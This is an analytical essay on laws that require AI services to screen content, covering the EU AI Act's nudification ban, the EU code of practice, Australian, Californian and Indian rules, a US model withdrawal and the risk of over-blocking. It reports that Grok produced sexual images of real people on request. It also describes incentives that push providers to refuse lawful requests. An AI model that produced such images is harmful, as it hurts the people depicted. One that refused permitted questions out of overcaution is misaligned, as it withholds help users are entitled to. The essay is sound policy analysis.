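The AI Act's new ban covers two kinds of system (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The first is intended to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The second is a general system that lacks adequate safeguards, if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical modification.

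If a photo-editing service lets a user upload a picture of a colleague and ask to see her naked, its provider could hardly argue after January 2026 that the request was unforeseeable. If ordinary users can get the image repeatedly, the result is also reproducible, and the service's legality depends on its safeguards.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists measures the provider could take, including checking prompts and outputs, classifying and filtering content, training the model to refuse, cleaning the training data and acting on users' reports. No single measure is compulsory. Under the regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, taking foreseeable misuse into account.

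One bad image therefore doesn't automatically put a general service in breach, but a provider that learns of misuse must take reasonable steps to correct it. In January, Grok made such images on request and added its main checks only after a public outcry. A service that did the same today would probably fail the test.

The regulation sets no numerical target like China's 95%. But if one photo editor blocks 99% of these requests and a competitor blocks 90%, the competitor may struggle to show that it matches the state of the art. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the ban began and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so providers have to comply before they know the final interpretation.

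The ban's rule on images made without consent covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity. It excludes cartoons, invented people and partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. Many of the swimwear pictures counted in the Grok estimate would therefore be outside the ban, even if they distressed the people shown. The rule also doesn't cover changing the background of an existing nude photograph, because that exposes nothing more.

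Under the regulation, the provider of a system meant to make intimate images of real people is expected to collect and document the consent of the people shown. A general image service usually cannot check consent, so its easiest course is to block all such images, including lawful ones that adults want to make of themselves.

Businesses that use someone else's system have a lighter duty and break the ban only if they use it for the purpose of making prohibited images. A magazine that retouches fashion photographs with a poorly protected tool does not break the ban, even if the tool accidentally produces a prohibited image. The business may still be liable for that image under other laws.

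### Enforcing the ban against small sites

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €700 million, while a nudification start-up with €2 million in turnover would face at most €140,000.

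Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Manipulated sexual images of eight members, all women, were online at the time. For another 22, a page about the politician linked to an image generator. Most of the harm they found was on small sites, often based abroad.

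A service built to generate fake nude images of people has no reason to filter them out, so regulators have to cut off access to it. When the ban began, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU a day later. One day is too short to judge the ban, but it shows that a legal prohibition doesn't take a website offline by itself.

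Removal rules apply only after an image has been posted. Britain and the United States now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours. The EU sets no fixed deadline, which Shultz and colleagues criticise. Removal can limit how far an image spreads, but someone has usually seen it by then, and the victim often has to find and report it. Screening stops services that cooperate from producing the image in the first place.

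### The EU's code for the most powerful models

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models covers models advanced enough to pose "systemic risks", such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. Providers that sign agree to assess these risks and reduce them to a level they can justify as acceptable.

The code's examples of how to do this include filtering inputs and outputs, cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. Anthropic and OpenAI combine several of these, but a company could in principle comply with the code without a separate filter if its other measures were strong enough. The code sets no minimum recall and no limit on false positives.

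Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still show in another way that it meets the AI Act's requirements. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

Under the copyright chapter, signatories should prevent their models from unlawfully reproducing protected works. Checking outputs for song lyrics would be one way to do that. Neither chapter covers the nurse's question, so the code gives her provider no guidance on whether to answer it.

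### Australia, California and India

Australia divides its rules by how serious the material is. A standard in force since December 2024 covers child sexual abuse and pro-terrorist material, including on higher-risk image generators. Codes that took effect for companion chatbots in March 2026 cover material that adults may see but children should not, such as explicit sexual content and encouragement of self-harm or eating disorders. Providers can block the material covered by the codes for everyone, or check users' ages and block it only for children. Age checks let adults keep access but require them to give up some privacy. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, enforces both the standard and the codes.

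California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can sustain a humanlike relationship with a user, but not customer-service bots. Operators of covered chatbots must have and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. For users known to be minors, operators must also take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report how often they made crisis referrals.

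In practice, an operator needs some way to detect people in crisis before it can refer them, but the law doesn't specify a classifier. It also doesn't specify whether a lethal dose counts as self-harm content when the user has given a professional reason for asking. If the nurse asked a companion chatbot, the operator could show a crisis number and still answer, or withhold the dose to be safe. A count of referrals would not separate correct ones from false alarms, so the 2027 reports will provide little information about how accurate the checks are.

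India's rules cover synthetic audio, images and video, but not ordinary text. A service that lets people create these media must use technical measures to stop them from making unlawful content, including child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and forged documents. It must also label the synthetic media it allows.

India also prohibits synthetic media that deceptively misrepresents a real person or event. Such media is much harder to screen for than nudity. A picture of a politician accepting cash could be a forgery, an illustration of a proven crime or a joke, and a classifier can't distinguish these from the picture alone. The rules also give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order, which leaves little time to check whether the order is right.

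A company that breaks the rules can lose its immunity from liability for what users post. This threat is strongest against social networks and weaker against a company whose own model made an image, because that company may never have had immunity for it.

### The June withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

The United States has no general federal law that requires AI services to screen prompts or answers. But on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their release. The models returned on 1 July.

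Export controls restrict who may receive a technology but don't set a standard for how well a chatbot's filter must work. The dates alone don't show whether doubts about Anthropic's screening led to the withdrawal. Anthropic made the best-documented changes to Fable 5's safeguards either before the withdrawal or more than a month after the models came back, so those changes don't explain Fable 5's return.

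An executive order from the same month calls for a voluntary arrangement that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the arrangement is a licensing system in practice. Under such a system, officials could make approval depend on stronger filters without publishing a standard. Companies would have to guess how much screening was enough, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the government had asked for too much.

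### Do these laws lead to over-blocking?

Critics of screening laws worry that companies will block too much, because most of these laws penalize companies for delivering harmful answers but not for blocking harmless ones. If a possible fine makes a miss 99 times as bad as a false alarm, rather than nine times, the threshold rule for calibrated scores lowers the flagging threshold from 10% to 1%. At least nine in ten of the newly flagged items would be harmless.

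Vague rules also give providers a reason to block borderline cases, because they don't know what "adequate" means. Governments can also choose categories that protect themselves. China's standard uses the same keyword lists and refusal tests for political dissent as for violence, and a filter built for one can easily be extended to the other. A ban on misleading pictures could give officials in any country a reason to suppress satire.

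The European Union accepts that its ban interferes with freedom of expression but defends it as proportionate because it covers only realistic images of identifiable people, allows images made with consent and requires only reasonable safeguards from general services. That is a good defence of the law as written, but a service may still block more than the law requires because consent is hard to check. India's rule on deceptive depictions is harder to defend because a filter would need the facts behind each picture to apply it.

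AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation, supported the EU ban but wanted limits on it. In April, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued in *Addition to the AI Act* that no provider can prevent every way around its safeguards, so the law should penalise only providers without adequate safeguards. They also warned that broad liability could harm open-source development. A developer can't screen requests that run on somebody else's computer, and Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann thought that anyone who removes a model's protections should be responsible for the result. The final text largely follows this approach and takes account of how a developer releases a model.

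They also wanted apps to obtain consent before creating any picture of a real person, except in art and satire. This could have caused far more blocking, since someone making a birthday card would have needed permission from everyone in the photograph. The regulation does not include this consent requirement.

The main argument for legal duties is that voluntary screening varies too much. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann acknowledge that most large general-purpose systems already had safeguards against sexual deepfakes. Grok, a widely used service, had weak ones. The people in the photographs had not chosen Grok, so they could not protect themselves by switching to a competitor with stronger safeguards. FAR.AI's tests found similarly large differences between leading models in other fields.

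This argument is strongest for harms to people who never used the service, and for content that is nearly always illegal. It is weaker for questions like the nurse's, where the same answer can help one user and endanger another. A law that measured only how much harmful content screening missed would push providers towards refusing such questions. China's cap on wrong refusals shows that a regulator can test for both missed harm and wrong refusals. A democratic government could use that method without adopting China's list of forbidden subjects.
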